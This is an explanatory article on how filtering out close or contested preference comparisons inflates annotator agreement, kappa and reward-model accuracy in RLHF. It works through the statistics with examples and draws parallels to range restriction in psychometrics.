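# How selecting easy comparisons inflates annotator agreement and reward model accuracy

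## How human comparisons are collected and scored

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgements of their answers. Annotators read two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. Developers use many thousands of these choices to train a reward model, which gives any answer a numerical score, and then adjust the language model so that its answers score higher. RLHF is now one of several techniques that developers use in post-training, the stage after a model's initial training on text. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), post-training developed around RLHF.

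Developers usually offer two figures as evidence that the process worked. The agreement rate is how often two annotators choose the same answer. Held-out accuracy is how often the reward model scores the human's choice higher, measured on comparisons set aside before training. Both figures depend on the comparisons as well as on the people and the model. When one answer is plainly wrong, nearly every annotator will choose the other, and even a mediocre reward model will usually do the same, but careful annotators will split when the two answers are almost equally good.

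The same annotators and model can therefore score very differently on different sets of comparisons. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026) asked experts to rank research reports from six AI systems. Pairs of experts agreed on 55.0% of comparisons across all six systems, but on 73.1% of those between a high-ranked system and the lowest-ranked one. Between the same two sets, agreement between the experts and an automated judge rose from 51.6% to 83.7%.

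### From a prompt to a reward model

*Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024) points out that technical reports on leading language models give little detail about their preference data. *LLAMA 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) is a partial exception, as it describes Meta's process from the first prompt to the final training run.

Each annotator at Meta wrote a prompt, and two variants of the language model answered it, with different randomness settings so that the answers would differ. The annotator had to pick one answer and rate how much better it was: "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" or "negligibly better/unsure". There was no option for a tie, though "negligibly better/unsure" comes close to one. The HelpSteer3 dataset, which *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) analyses, also forces a choice, but it records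 each judgement as a number from −3 to 3 with no zero.

Meta gathered more than 1.4 million comparisons in weekly batches. It needed new comparisons because each round of training changed the language model's answers, and a reward model can quickly lose accuracy on answers unlike those in its training data.

Meta's developers started with a copy of the chat model and replaced the part that predicts the next word with one that outputs a single number. The resulting reward model takes a prompt and one answer, and returns a score. Training adjusts it to score the chosen answer in each comparison above the rejected one, with a wider gap where the annotator expressed a stronger preference. The developers held out 1,000 comparisons from every batch as a test set.

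Meta then used the scores to train the language model. For each prompt, it sampled several answers from the model and trained the model on the one with the highest score. In later rounds, it added a reinforcement learning algorithm that uses the score as its reward. The annotators' choices affect the language model only through these scores, so developers care how well the reward model predicts those choices.

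### The Bradley-Terry model

The usual link between scores and choices is a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers to the same prompt, the probability that an annotator prefers A is a logistic function of the difference:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

When two responses have equal scores, each has a 50% probability of being chosen. The probability that the higher-scoring response is chosen rises to about 73% with a difference of 1, 88% with a difference of 2 and 95% with a difference of 3. Only the difference matters, so scores of 1 and 2 imply the same probabilities as scores of 11 and 12. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, by minimising the average of −log P(chosen over rejected) across the training data.

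The formula rests on the strong assumption that each answer has one true score for everybody and that each annotator's choice is a separate draw with the probability above. Under this assumption, people disagree only because the gap in quality or appeal between the two answers is small. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) likewise says that evaluators struggle to pick the better of two similar items and that the model treats all evaluators alike. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a technical handbook, lists four assumptions of the model, including transitive preferences, a single scale of reward and no annotator effects, and adds that real data often violate them.

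Suppose half the annotators firmly prefer short answers and half firmly prefer long ones. Their votes will split evenly between a short answer and a long one, so the Bradley-Terry model will fit equal scores to the two, just as it would for two nearly identical answers that left every annotator undecided. *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Gooding and Mansoor, 2023) shows a real example in which two summaries of a post about a road trip each received 11 of 22 votes. That count is consistent with both 22 undecided people and two groups of 11 who wanted different things from a summary.

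A comparison is close if each annotator finds the two answers nearly equal, and contested if annotators split on it for any reason. Collecting more choices between two answers may not show why annotators split. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a result by Qin and colleagues that such choices cannot identify the mix of preferences in a varied group of annotators, and that identifying it requires rankings of three or more answers.

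### Measures of agreement and accuracy

An example from Krippendorff (2011), *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, can illustrate all the agreement measures. Two observers, Meg and Owen, sort ten items into two categories. Here, the items represent comparisons and the categories represent "first answer better" and "second answer better". Meg chooses the first answer in eight of the ten comparisons, and Owen chooses it in six. They make the same choice in six.

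The agreement rate is the number of matching judgements divided by the total:

agreement rate = matches / comparisons = 6/10 = 0.60

Artstein and Poesio explain in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* that the standard way to measure agreement among more than two annotators is to calculate the share of annotator pairs that agree. If two annotators choose A and a third chooses B, one of the three pairs agrees, so agreement on that comparison is one third.

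Some of this agreement is due to chance. Two annotators choosing at random between two responses would agree half the time, or a third of the time if a tie were a third, equally likely option. The agreement rate also depends on how analysts score comparisons that only one annotator calls a tie. Hwang and colleagues counted these as disagreements, and report that giving them half credit would raise agreement from 55.0% to 82.9%. Half credit for every disagreement would add only 22.5 points, so the higher figure must reflect some other change in the scoring as well.

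Cohen's kappa subtracts the agreement that chance would produce and divides by the most that anyone could achieve beyond it:

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Multiplying the two annotators' rates of choosing each option and adding the results gives the expected agreement. For Meg and Owen, this is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.56. Kappa is then (0.60 − 0.56) / 0.44, or 0.09, because their six matches out of ten barely exceed the 5.6 expected by chance.

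The correction for chance agreement is largest when annotators mostly choose one option. In one set of judgements from *PairPref* (2026), a benchmark of how AI assistants use stored preferences, two annotators agreed 97.75% of the time. The agreement expected by chance was 97.77%, so kappa was −0.010.

If developers shuffle the order of the answers in preference data, each annotator will choose the first one about half the time. The agreement expected by chance will then be close to 0.5, and kappa will be close to twice the agreement rate minus one. An agreement rate of 0.73, for example, gives a kappa of about 0.46. Kappa on such data is the agreement rate on a different scale, so removing the close comparisons will raise it too. Bland warns more generally in *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa* that kappa is specific to the population that supplied the cases.

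Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

alpha = 1 − observed disagreement / expected disagreement

Krippendorff's alpha pools everyone's judgements to estimate how often annotators would disagree by chance. Meg and Owen together chose the first answer 14 times and the second 6 times. Two judgements drawn at random from these 20, without replacement, would differ with probability 2 × 14 × 6 / (20 × 19), or 0.442. The observed disagreement is 0.40, so alpha is 1 − 0.40/0.442, or 0.095. Alpha also works with any number of annotators and with missing judgements, so it suits projects where each annotator handles only part of the data. A high value on any of these measures shows only consistency, since two observers can share a prejudice and both be wrong, as Artstein and Poesio note.

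Held-out accuracy compares the reward model with people:

held-out accuracy = comparisons on which r(chosen) > r(rejected) / all test comparisons

Suppose a test set has four comparisons. The reward model's scores for the chosen and rejected answers are 2.1 and 0.4 in the first, 1.3 and 1.2 in the second, −0.5 and −0.9 in the third, and 0.2 and 0.6 in the fourth. The chosen answer scores higher in the first three, so accuracy is 75%. The second comparison counts as much as the first, though its scores differ by only 0.1.

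A reward model's accuracy can stay high even as its predictions become less confident. When Shen and colleagues swapped the chosen and rejected answers in 30% of cases in four datasets, the reward models kept between 79% and 95% of their best accuracy, but their predicted probabilities moved towards 50%.

Accuracy also depends on what counts as the human choice. In Meta's procedure, the label is the single vote of the annotator who wrote the prompt. Other projects collect several votes and take the majority. If 70% of annotators would prefer answer A, a reward model that picks A will match a single vote 70% of the time and the majority of three votes about 78% of the time. In the summarisation data that Gooding and Mansoor used, the original researchers had found 72% agreement between annotators and 77% when they took the majority of three. A majority label removes some chance variation but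 doesn't record how many people voted the other way.

### Where clear comparisons gain a larger share

A clear comparison is one on which nearly all annotators would choose the same answer. Selection by clarity is any step that makes such comparisons a larger share of the data. It can happen at six points:

- Developers choose which prompts to annotate and which candidate answers to pair, two decisions that *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) treats separately, and answers from a strong and a weak system will usually make a clear comparison.
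- A person or a program screens the pairs and discards those without a visible difference.
- Annotators skip hard cases or call them ties, and analysts leave these out, as *DualEval* (2026) does when it tests reward models only on comparisons with a decisive human winner.
- Developers keep only comparisons with a high preference strength, such as "much better".
- Developers drop comparisons on which raters disagree, as *Omni-Reward* (2025) did with 15% of its samples.
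- Analysts score the reward model only where it is confident, meaning where its two scores lie far apart.

A project can combine several of these practices. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) screened 100 candidate pairs per participant down to 15 and offered a tie option. It tested its model only on "much better" choices and also reported the model's accuracy on the most confident quarter of those choices.

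Researchers can select easy comparisons without intending to. In one follow-up study, Hwang and colleagues let annotators skip material outside their expertise but told them to avoid skipping where possible, because it could skew the data towards simpler cases.

### Selection in the training set and in the test set

Filtering the training data produces a different reward model, which may prove better or worse on a fair test. Filtering the test data instead changes the reported accuracy of a fixed model, because the model's score for each answer stays the same but the accuracy is averaged over a different set of comparisons.

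Gooding and Mansoor tested how the choice of training comparisons affects a reward model. They drew four training sets of 2,000 comparisons each from the same summarisation data. The first contained the comparisons with the highest agreement, the second those with the lowest, the third a spread of agreement levels that matched the original data, and the fourth a random sample. They trained a reward model on each set and tested all four models on the same 1,267 randomly chosen comparisons, so any differences in the results must come from the models. The model trained on the matched spread did best, and the one trained on low-agreement comparisons did worst.

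Few projects keep training and test comparisons this separate. Developers often collect one pool of comparisons and split it afterwards, as Meta did when it held out part of each batch. Any selection during pairing, screening or annotation then affects both sets. If accuracy rises after the selection changes, the model may be better, the test may be easier, or both. Developers can distinguish these causes only by scoring the old model on the new test set or the new model on the old one. Agreement rates involve no training, and analysts compute them on comparisons that received at least two judgements and passed the filters, so any earlier selection can change the result.

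## Why dropping close comparisons raises both numbers

Leaving out the comparisons that divide annotators raises both the agreement rate and held-out accuracy, because both are averages over the comparisons that remain. A simple probability calculation shows how large the rise can be.

### Formulas for one comparison

Let p be the share of annotators who would choose the more popular of two answers, the favoured answer. Two annotators drawn at random will both choose it with probability p × p, and will both choose the other answer with probability (1 − p) × (1 − p). Adding these gives:

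agreement rate = p² + (1 − p)²

The agreement rate falls quickly as annotators become more divided. It is 0.82 when nine in ten prefer the same answer, 0.58 when seven in ten do, and 0.50 when they split evenly.

Suppose the test label is one person's vote. A reward model that picks the favoured answer will match a random vote with probability p, and one that picks the other answer will match it with probability 1 − p. No model can do better than the larger of these, which is the human ceiling:

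human ceiling = max(p, 1 − p)

Real reward models sometimes pick the less popular answer. Suppose that, among comparisons with the same p, a model picks the favoured answer in a share q of them. It matches a vote if the model and the annotator both pick the favoured answer or both pick the other one:

held-out accuracy = qp + (1 − q)(1 − p)

This assumes that the model's errors are unrelated to which annotator happened to supply the label.

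The ceiling is higher than the agreement rate unless annotators are unanimous or evenly split. At p = 0.75, the ceiling is 0.75, but two annotators agree only 62.5% of the time because either of them may hold the minority view. A reward model can therefore match human votes more often than people match each other, even if its judgement is no better than theirs.

The agreement rate also limits the ceiling. If a pool of comparisons has an average agreement rate of A, its average ceiling is at most ½ + √((A − ½)/2). In *ReFigBench* (2026), a benchmark in which AI systems rebuild scientific figures as editable slides, an automated judge matched 72.4% of decisive human choices, while annotators agreed with each other on 59.1% of the 154 pairs that more than one of them had judged. That agreement rate implies a ceiling of at most 71%, so the judge seems to have slightly exceeded it. But with only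 154 pairs, the agreement rate has a margin of error of about eight points either way, so the excess is probably noise.

One person may choose differently on different days, so p can be below 1 even when the population isn't divided. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* had ten participants repeat 75 comparisons after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer 68.0% of the time. The rate was 73.9% where they had originally called one answer "much better" and 58.6% where they had called it "slightly better". Dropping the slight preferences raised people's agreement with themselves by about six points.

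### A worked example

Consider a pool with equal numbers of clear, middling and close comparisons. The favoured answer has the support of 95% of annotators in the clear group, 75% in the middling group and 55% in the close group. A fixed reward model picks the favoured answer 95%, 80% and 60% of the time, as it too has more difficulty with small gaps. The formulas give these values for each group:

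| Group | p | q | Agreement rate | Held-out accuracy | Human ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.905 | 0.905 | 0.95 |
| Middling | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.625 | 0.650 | 0.75 |
| Close | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.505 | 0.510 | 0.55 |

The results would be the same if the last group were contested for some other reason.

Developers would report averages over the groups they keep. The following sections explain the corrections in the last two columns. All values were calculated from unrounded figures.

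| Comparisons kept | Agreement rate | Held-out accuracy | Human ceiling | Kappa | Accuracy ÷ ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three groups | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.36 | 0.92 |
| Clear and middling | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.53 | 0.91 |
| Clear only | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.95 |

Dropping the close group adds about nine points to both agreement and accuracy. Keeping only the clear group adds at least about 22 points to each. For comparison, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a gain of about ten points over earlier reward models on two benchmarks as substantial.

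The close group lowers accuracy but reveals little about how good the model is. If the model picked the favoured answer in every close comparison instead of in 60% of them, its accuracy on that group would rise only from 0.51 to 0.55.

The size of the increase follows a simple rule:

increase = share dropped × (average on the kept comparisons − average on the dropped ones)

In the example, developers drop a third of the pool. The agreement rate is 0.765 on the comparisons they keep and 0.505 on those they drop. Dropping them raises the agreement rate by a third of the difference, or 0.087.

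The same rule can be used to calculate agreement on the dropped comparisons from published figures. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) compared the language model GPT-4's choices with human votes on pairs of chatbot answers. In one set of 1,343 votes, the two agreed 66% of the time when ties counted as a third option. They agreed 85% of the time on the 859 votes where neither chose a tie, so agreement on the other 484 must have been about 32%, close to the 33% expected from choosing at random among three options. Leaving out those 484 votes, a little over a third of the total, raised agreement by 19 percentage points.

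Accuracy rises only if the model does better on the comparisons that remain than on those dropped. In *ReFigBench*, the automated judge agreed with people about half the time when its scores for two figures differed by less than two points, and 87.0% of the time when they differed by more than ten. The increase can be much smaller if the comparisons that people find easier are not much easier for the model. In *TASTE*, Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) had panels of five professional designers compare AI-generated graphics, and trained a model to predict each panel's majority choice. The model's accuracy was 60.2% where the designers split 3–2, 60.0% where they split 4–1 and 65.3% where they were unanimous. Keeping only the unanimous comparisons would have raised its overall accuracy from 61.1% to 65.3%.

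### Correcting for chance

Correcting for chance doesn't remove the effect of easy comparisons, because guessing produces as much agreement on easy ones as on hard ones. If developers shuffle the two answers, kappa is twice the agreement rate minus one, whichever comparisons they keep, so it rises by twice as many points as the agreement rate. In the example, dropping the close group raises kappa from 0.36 to 0.53, and keeping only the clear group raises it to 0.81.

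Some researchers report twice the agreement rate minus one even when annotators favour one option. *AVCORP* (2026) calls this PABAK, short for prevalence- and bias-adjusted kappa. The adjustment can change the score a lot. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* describes a case where two examiners gave matching yes-or-no ratings for 53 of 60 eyes. Kappa was only 0.18, because 52 of the 53 matches were "yes". Rebalancing the matches to 27 "yes" and 26 "no" raised kappa to 0.77, though the examiners still agreed on 53 eyes.

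Selection by clarity can therefore lower the ordinary kappa if the labels are unbalanced. Suppose the favoured answer in the worked example always comes from the same AI system, and analysts record the same votes by which system won instead of which position. Annotators choose that system 75% of the time across the whole pool, so expected agreement is 0.625 and kappa is 0.14. Dropping the close group raises the agreement rate but lowers kappa to 0.08. In the clear group alone, kappa is zero, because two people who each choose the same system 95% of the time would agree on 90.5% of comparisons by chance.

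Dropping ties changes the mix of comparisons and also raises the level of chance agreement from a third to a half. *Beyond Correlation* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes Randolph's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement by assuming that guessers choose all the options equally often. For the GPT-4 figures, kappa is 0.49 with ties and 0.70 without them. The higher chance level accounts for part of the original 19-point rise, but a large difference remains after the correction.

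*Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026) found a similar difference among human annotators. Five annotators compared 120 pairs of answers, and their alpha was 0.47 with ties included. Kappa between two annotators averaged 0.68 on the comparisons where both had picked a side. Alpha and kappa aren't identical measures, but it is fairly clear that ties caused the difference, since 63% of the disagreements were between a tie and a decisive choice.

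### Dividing by the human ceiling

Another correction divides the reward model's accuracy by the human ceiling, because nobody could predict single votes perfectly on comparisons that divide annotators. In the worked example, this ratio is 0.92 for the whole pool, 0.91 without the close group and 0.95 for the clear group alone. Going from the whole pool to the clear group alone raises raw accuracy by almost 22 points, but raises the ratio by between three and four.

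The small change is partly misleading, because the ratio is generous to poor models on close comparisons. A coin flip is right half the time everywhere, which is 91% of the ceiling in the close group but only 53% in the clear group. Subtracting 0.5 from both accuracy and ceiling before dividing removes this advantage:

(accuracy − 0.5) / (ceiling − 0.5)

In the example, the expression equals 0.75 for the whole pool, 0.79 without the close group and 0.90 for the clear group alone. Within each group, it equals 2q − 1, which depends only on q, the rate at which the model picks the favoured answer. If q were the same in every group, selection would not change the result. Here the model is worse at recognising small gaps, and no adjustment for human disagreement can remove that part of the difference.

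Researchers also have to estimate the ceiling, usually from a few votes per comparison. Zhu and colleagues calculated how often a single designer sides with the panel's majority by taking the share of the five votes that went to the winner. That share was 1.0 for unanimous comparisons, 0.8 for 4–1 splits and 0.6 for 3–2 splits, and it averaged 0.741. Their model reached 82% of this ceiling overall but only 65% on unanimous comparisons. Keeping only the clearest comparisons would therefore have raised the model's accuracy but lowered it as a percentage of the ceiling.

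This method overestimates the ceiling, however. Five people flipping coins would split 3–2 in 20 cases out of 32, split 4–1 in 10 and be unanimous in 2. The estimated ceiling would average 0.69, though no model could predict the flips more than half the time. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) addresses the same kind of bias in emotion labels, where earlier work on annotator disagreement had not corrected for the small number of annotations per item. The bias is greatest among unanimous comparisons, whose estimated ceiling is always 1.0.

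### Selecting on the votes themselves

So far, the developers in the example have known which group each comparison belongs to. In practice, developers often have only a few votes on each comparison, and use the same votes both to decide which comparisons to keep and to measure agreement.

Suppose three annotators judge every comparison in the pool, and developers keep only those on which all three agree. The probability that all three agree is p³ + (1 − p)³, which is 0.86 in the clear group, 0.44 in the middling group and 0.26 in the close group. Developers keep about 52% of the pool. Of the comparisons they keep, 55% are clear, 28% are middling and 17% are close.

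Agreement among the original votes is now 1.00, because developers removed every comparison with a disagreement. If new annotators judged the same comparisons, they would agree about 76% of the time. The whole pool had an agreement rate of 0.68, so the increase has two parts:

- Easier comparisons account for the rise from 0.68 to 0.76. New annotators would also agree more on this set than on the original pool.
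- Reuse of the votes accounts for the rise from 0.76 to 1.00. It would disappear if anyone repeated the annotation.

Three quarters of the apparent improvement comes from using the same votes to select comparisons and to measure agreement. If all the annotators flipped coins, a quarter of the comparisons would still have three matching votes, and agreement on these would be 1.00. New coin flips for the same comparisons would match half the time.

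The reward model's accuracy also rises, from 0.69 on single votes from the whole pool to 0.77 on new single votes for the kept comparisons. Measured against the unanimous labels for the kept comparisons, it is 0.83. The last six points come from the change of labels, because three matching votes identify the favoured answer more reliably than one vote does. Scoring a model against more reliable labels can be reasonable, but the result isn't comparable with accuracy on single votes.

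Elangovan and colleagues show both effects in real data. They used 10,000 sentence pairs for which five people had judged whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. The annotators were unanimous on 58% of the pairs. Their alpha was 0.70 on all pairs and 1.00 on the unanimous ones, where two versions of kappa were also 1.00. A language model's labels matched the human majority on 82% of all pairs and 89% of the unanimous ones.

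To separate easier items from reused votes, researchers need votes that played no part in the selection. He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, did this with programmers' descriptions of their code changes. Six volunteers had rated 400 descriptions from 0 to 4 on how well they captured what had changed and, separately, why. The researchers measured the alpha between each rater and the median of the other five:

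| Descriptions included | What changed | Why it changed |
|---|---|---|
| All 400 | 0.65 | 0.78 |
| Unanimous among the other five raters | 0.93 | 0.76 |
| Unanimous among all six raters | 1.00 | 1.00 |

When the researchers measured agreement with a rater who had not influenced the selection, most of the increase remained for the ratings of what had changed, but none remained for the ratings of why it had changed. For the "why" ratings, alpha was even slightly lower than it was across all 400 descriptions. He and colleagues note that the scores on unanimous "why" items were skewed, which can lower alpha just as unbalanced labels lower kappa. The split between the two parts can therefore be very different in real datasets than in the worked example.

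*Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone* (2026), a study of grammar correction, used one panel to select comparisons and another to measure agreement. Three language models judged pairs of corrections, and the study kept the pairs on which all three agreed. Four people then judged 50 of the kept pairs and 50 of the discarded pairs, on which the models had split 2–1. The people agreed with each other more often on the kept pairs. When they reached a consensus, it matched the models' label for 77.4% of the kept pairs and 57.9% of the discarded ones. Because these people did not help select the pairs, their higher agreement reflects easier comparisons rather than the same votes being used for both selection and measurement.

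#### Discarding votes as well as comparisons

Developers can also keep a comparison but discard the votes that differ from the rest. If five annotators choose between two answers, at least three of them must agree. Keeping only the three most similar votes would therefore produce perfect agreement on every comparison, even if the annotators chose at random.

In *HelpSteer2*, Wang, Dong and colleagues at NVIDIA (2024) used a rule of this kind on ratings with more than two levels, where it doesn't guarantee perfect agreement. They collected up to five ratings of each answer and kept the three that agreed most. They measured agreement with a version of kappa that penalises each disagreement by the square of its distance on the scale. Kappa for helpfulness rose from 0.465 in the initial ratings to 0.706 after changes that included this rule, clearer guidelines, extra reviews and the removal of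 annotators who often disagreed with others. Some of that increase may reflect better annotation. The final increase, to 0.791, came from selection alone, when the researchers dropped the samples on which ratings still differed by more than two points, about 10% of the total.

Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) applied similar rules in *HelpSteer2-Preference* to choices between two answers, on the same −3 to 3 scale as HelpSteer3. Kappa for the raw choices was 0.489. It rose to 0.843 after they kept the three most similar votes on each comparison and removed the 10% of comparisons where even these differed by more than two points. It reached 0.878 after they also excluded the comparisons whose average rounded to zero, 22% of the total.

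They concluded that removing outlying votes is an effective way to improve agreement. But if the votes on one comparison were −3, 1, 2 and 3, the rule would keep the last three and record a fairly strong preference for the second answer. The annotator who thought the first answer much better would no longer affect kappa. Kappa would rise whether that annotator had made a mistake or had sincerely disagreed for good reasons. The final figure measures how consistent the remaining votes are, and new annotators would probably agree less.

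Wang, Zeng and colleagues report a kappa of 0.890 for the later HelpSteer3 data, which went through similar filtering. They credit strict recruitment and quality control, as well as the removal of outlying votes and high-disagreement samples. They list this figure beside the earlier dataset's 0.878, which excludes comparisons whose average rounds to zero. The new figure includes those comparisons, so the matching figure from the earlier paper is 0.843.

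The practice also occurs outside training data for language models. *Identifying Quality Indicators in Student Self-Reflections in Software Engineering* (2026) describes a study by Nehyba and Štefánik in which pairs of annotators had kappas between 0.10 and 0.51. The researchers then kept only sentences on which most annotators agreed, had their two most consistent annotators settle the remaining disagreements, and reported kappas between 0.35 and 0.67.

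Removing whole annotators has a similar effect. *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* began with six annotators and left out one whose agreement with the other five averaged 0.49, against 0.56 among those five. Average agreement over all pairs would have been about 0.54, so leaving that annotator out raised the average by only about 0.02. But even if all annotators are equally careful, one will agree least with the rest, and dropping that one raises the average.

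#### The same error in reverse

Selecting comparisons because annotators disagreed makes people look less consistent than they are. If developers in the worked example kept only the comparisons that split three annotators 2–1, the agreement rate on those votes would be one third, although new annotators would agree 59% of the time. A coin flip would match the original votes half the time, so it would seem to agree with people better than they agree with one another. Using simulated labels, Elangovan and colleagues found that a random labeller could appear to outperform people when many items were uncertain.

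He and colleagues found a similar illusion in ratings of code summaries. On summaries where three people gave three different scores for content, GPT-4-turbo's agreement with the median score was 0.43 higher than the agreement among the people. When the researchers put a human rater in the model's place and selected summaries on which the other two raters disagreed, the human had a similar apparent lead of 0.48 for Java code and 0.39 for Python.

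### When selection does not inflate the figures

Whether a high figure is inflated depends on which comparisons the claim covers. If a developer will use a reward model only to reject plainly bad answers, its accuracy of 0.91 on the clear group is the relevant figure, and adding close comparisons to the test would understate how well it does that task. Discarding comparisons at random, or for a reason unrelated to how much annotators agree, doesn't inflate the figures either. The figures are sound when the kept comparisons have the same mix of difficulty as those the claim covers.

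By the same standard, an unfiltered pool can also give figures that are too high. A developer who samples several answers from one language model and uses the reward model to choose the best, as Meta did, may face mostly close comparisons. If 80% of the comparisons were like the close group and the rest were split evenly between the other two groups, the example model's accuracy would be 0.56, compared with 0.69 on the unfiltered pool, where each group makes up a third.

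Matching the mix of comparisons doesn't correct for using the same votes to select comparisons and measure agreement. If a developer makes a claim only about comparisons that three annotators judged unanimously, those votes give an agreement rate of 1.00, but new annotators in the example would agree on only 76% of the comparisons. The 1.00 therefore overestimates how consistently people judge that set.

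## What psychometrics says about range and item difficulty

The same problem arises in psychometrics, the study of how to measure abilities and other mental traits. One of the field's oldest findings is that a test's statistics depend on who takes it. For example, a vocabulary test that easily separates ten-year-olds from adults may hardly separate professors of English from one another.

### Comparisons as test takers

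In classical test theory, a person's score is the sum of a true score and a random error. Reliability is the share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences between people:

reliability = true variance / (true variance + error variance)

If the same people take two equivalent versions of a test, and their measurement errors on the two are unrelated, the correlation between the two sets of scores equals the test's reliability.

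In preference data, comparisons take the place of test-takers. The trait being measured is the gap in quality between the two answers, which is positive when the first answer is better. Each annotator acts as one version of the test, giving a noisy rating of the gap, for example from −3 to 3. Reliability is the correlation between two annotators' ratings across the comparisons.

If developers shuffle the order of the two answers in each comparison, the gaps in quality between the first and second answers average zero. Close comparisons lie in the middle of the distribution and clear ones at the two ends. Dropping the close comparisons therefore makes the gaps vary more than in the original pool, which psychometricians call range enhancement, and this usually raises correlations and reliability. Range restriction occurs when the gaps vary less than they would across answers in general, as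 when developers compare only similar answers, such as two samples from one well-trained model. It usually lowers correlations and reliability.

### How selection changes a correlation

Among 668 people who took both the SAT and the ACT, two US college admissions tests, scores on the two tests correlated at 0.66. The textbook chapter *Direct Selection* shows that the correlation falls to 0.43 among those with SAT scores above 1200, because they differ less from one another than the full group does.

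Karl Pearson published the mathematics in 1903, in a paper on natural selection, where he argued that selection must change correlations. Some biologists had thought that the correlation between the sizes of two organs might be the same in every race of a species. Early measurements of crabs seemed to support them, but finer tests showed that the correlation varied between local races. *Referee's report by James Whitbread Lee Glaisher* (1902) advised the Royal Society that the mathematics was sound, but recommended publication mainly because the paper belonged to a series and its formulas ought to be on record.

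Psychologists needed those formulas for hiring and admissions. An employer wants to know how well a test would predict performance among all applicants, but it usually knows only how well the people it hired perform. *Correction for Range Restriction* (Carretta and Ree, 2021) describes a wartime study by Robert Thorndike that showed the size of the problem. The US Army Air Corps admitted 1,036 soldiers to pilot training regardless of their aptitude scores. In the full group, every test had a significant positive correlation with success in training. Among the soldiers who would have met the standards used at the end of the war, some correlations were not significant and one was negative.

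Thorndike's 1949 book set out several corrections. The best known, Case II, estimates the correlation in the unselected group from the correlation r in the selected one:

corrected correlation = U × r / √(1 + (U² − 1) × r²)

U is the standard deviation of the selection variable in the unselected group divided by its standard deviation in the selected group. The formula assumes that researchers selected directly on one of the two variables, that the relationship is linear, and that the spread of points around the line is constant. In the SAT example, U is 1.95 and the corrected correlation is 0.68, close to the true 0.66. The formula also works for range enhancement, where U is below 1 and the correction lowers the correlation.

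### Reliability when the error stays the same

A related formula shows how reliability changes with the spread of true scores. *Procedures in employment psychology*, a handbook from the 1920s, takes it from a textbook by the statistician Truman Kelley. Error variance equals total variance multiplied by one minus the reliability. If the error variance is the same in two groups, then:

new reliability = 1 − (1 − old reliability) / u²

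Here, u is the standard deviation of scores in the new group divided by that in the old one. In the handbook's example, a test has a reliability of 0.50 in the old group. If scores in the new group have twice the standard deviation, the reliability there is 1 − 0.50/4, or about 0.87.

Suppose the true gaps in a pool of comparisons follow a normal distribution around zero, and annotators' ratings have a reliability of 0.60. If the total variance is 1, the true variance is 0.60 and the error variance is 0.40. If developers keep only the comparisons whose true gap is more than one standard deviation from zero (32% of them), the true variance grows about 2.5 times, to 1.51, while the error variance stays at 0.40. Reliability rises to 1.51/1.91, or 0.79.

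The same assumptions give the reliability of the comparisons that developers dropped. They also give an agreement rate, if each annotator simply votes for the answer that seems better and the errors are normal too:

| Comparisons | Share of pool | True variance | Reliability of ratings | Agreement rate of votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Gap above one standard deviation | 32% | 1.51 | 0.79 | 0.91 |
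| Gap below one standard deviation | 68% | 0.17 | 0.30 | 0.61 |

The annotators and the size of their errors are the same in every row. A developer who compared only similar answers might report a reliability of 0.30 and conclude that the annotators were careless, while one who compared only very different answers might report 0.79 and conclude that they were well trained.

The error variance can stay the same only if developers select comparisons without looking at the ratings. Hunter, Schmidt and Le (2006), in *Implications of Direct and Indirect Range Restriction for Meta-Analysis Methods and Findings*, call this indirect selection. An employer who hires on school qualifications cannot know what errors people will make on a later test, so the choice changes the spread of true scores but not the spread of errors. Developers also select indirectly when they choose which AI systems to compare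 before anyone has voted. Such selection can raise correlations. In a simulation in the chapter *Indirect Selection*, two variables correlated at 0.50 with each other and at 0.80 with a third. Keeping only the cases more than one standard deviation from the mean on the third variable raised the correlation between the first two to 0.74.

### Extreme groups in psychology

Psychologists have often dropped the middle of a distribution on purpose. *Use of the Extreme Groups Approach* (Preacher, Rucker and colleagues, 2005) traces the practice to a study that Alfred Binet published in 1900. Binet took the five children judged most intelligent and the six judged least intelligent from a class of 32, and compared their results on a battery of mental tests.

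If a researcher can test only 100 people, choosing them from the two ends of the distribution makes it easier to detect a relationship. Several statisticians found that a simple comparison of two groups has the most power when each contains about 27% of the population. But choosing people this way also exaggerates the strength of the relationship. For normally distributed scores, taking only the top and bottom quarters turns a correlation of 0.50 into about 0.62. Preacher and colleagues simulated 51,000 data sets with true correlations from 0 to 1, and *Extreme Groups Designs* (Preacher, 2015) describes the inflation as greatest near 0.5. In 1961, the statistician Leonard Feldt warned that researchers should use extreme groups to decide whether a relationship exists, not to measure its strength.

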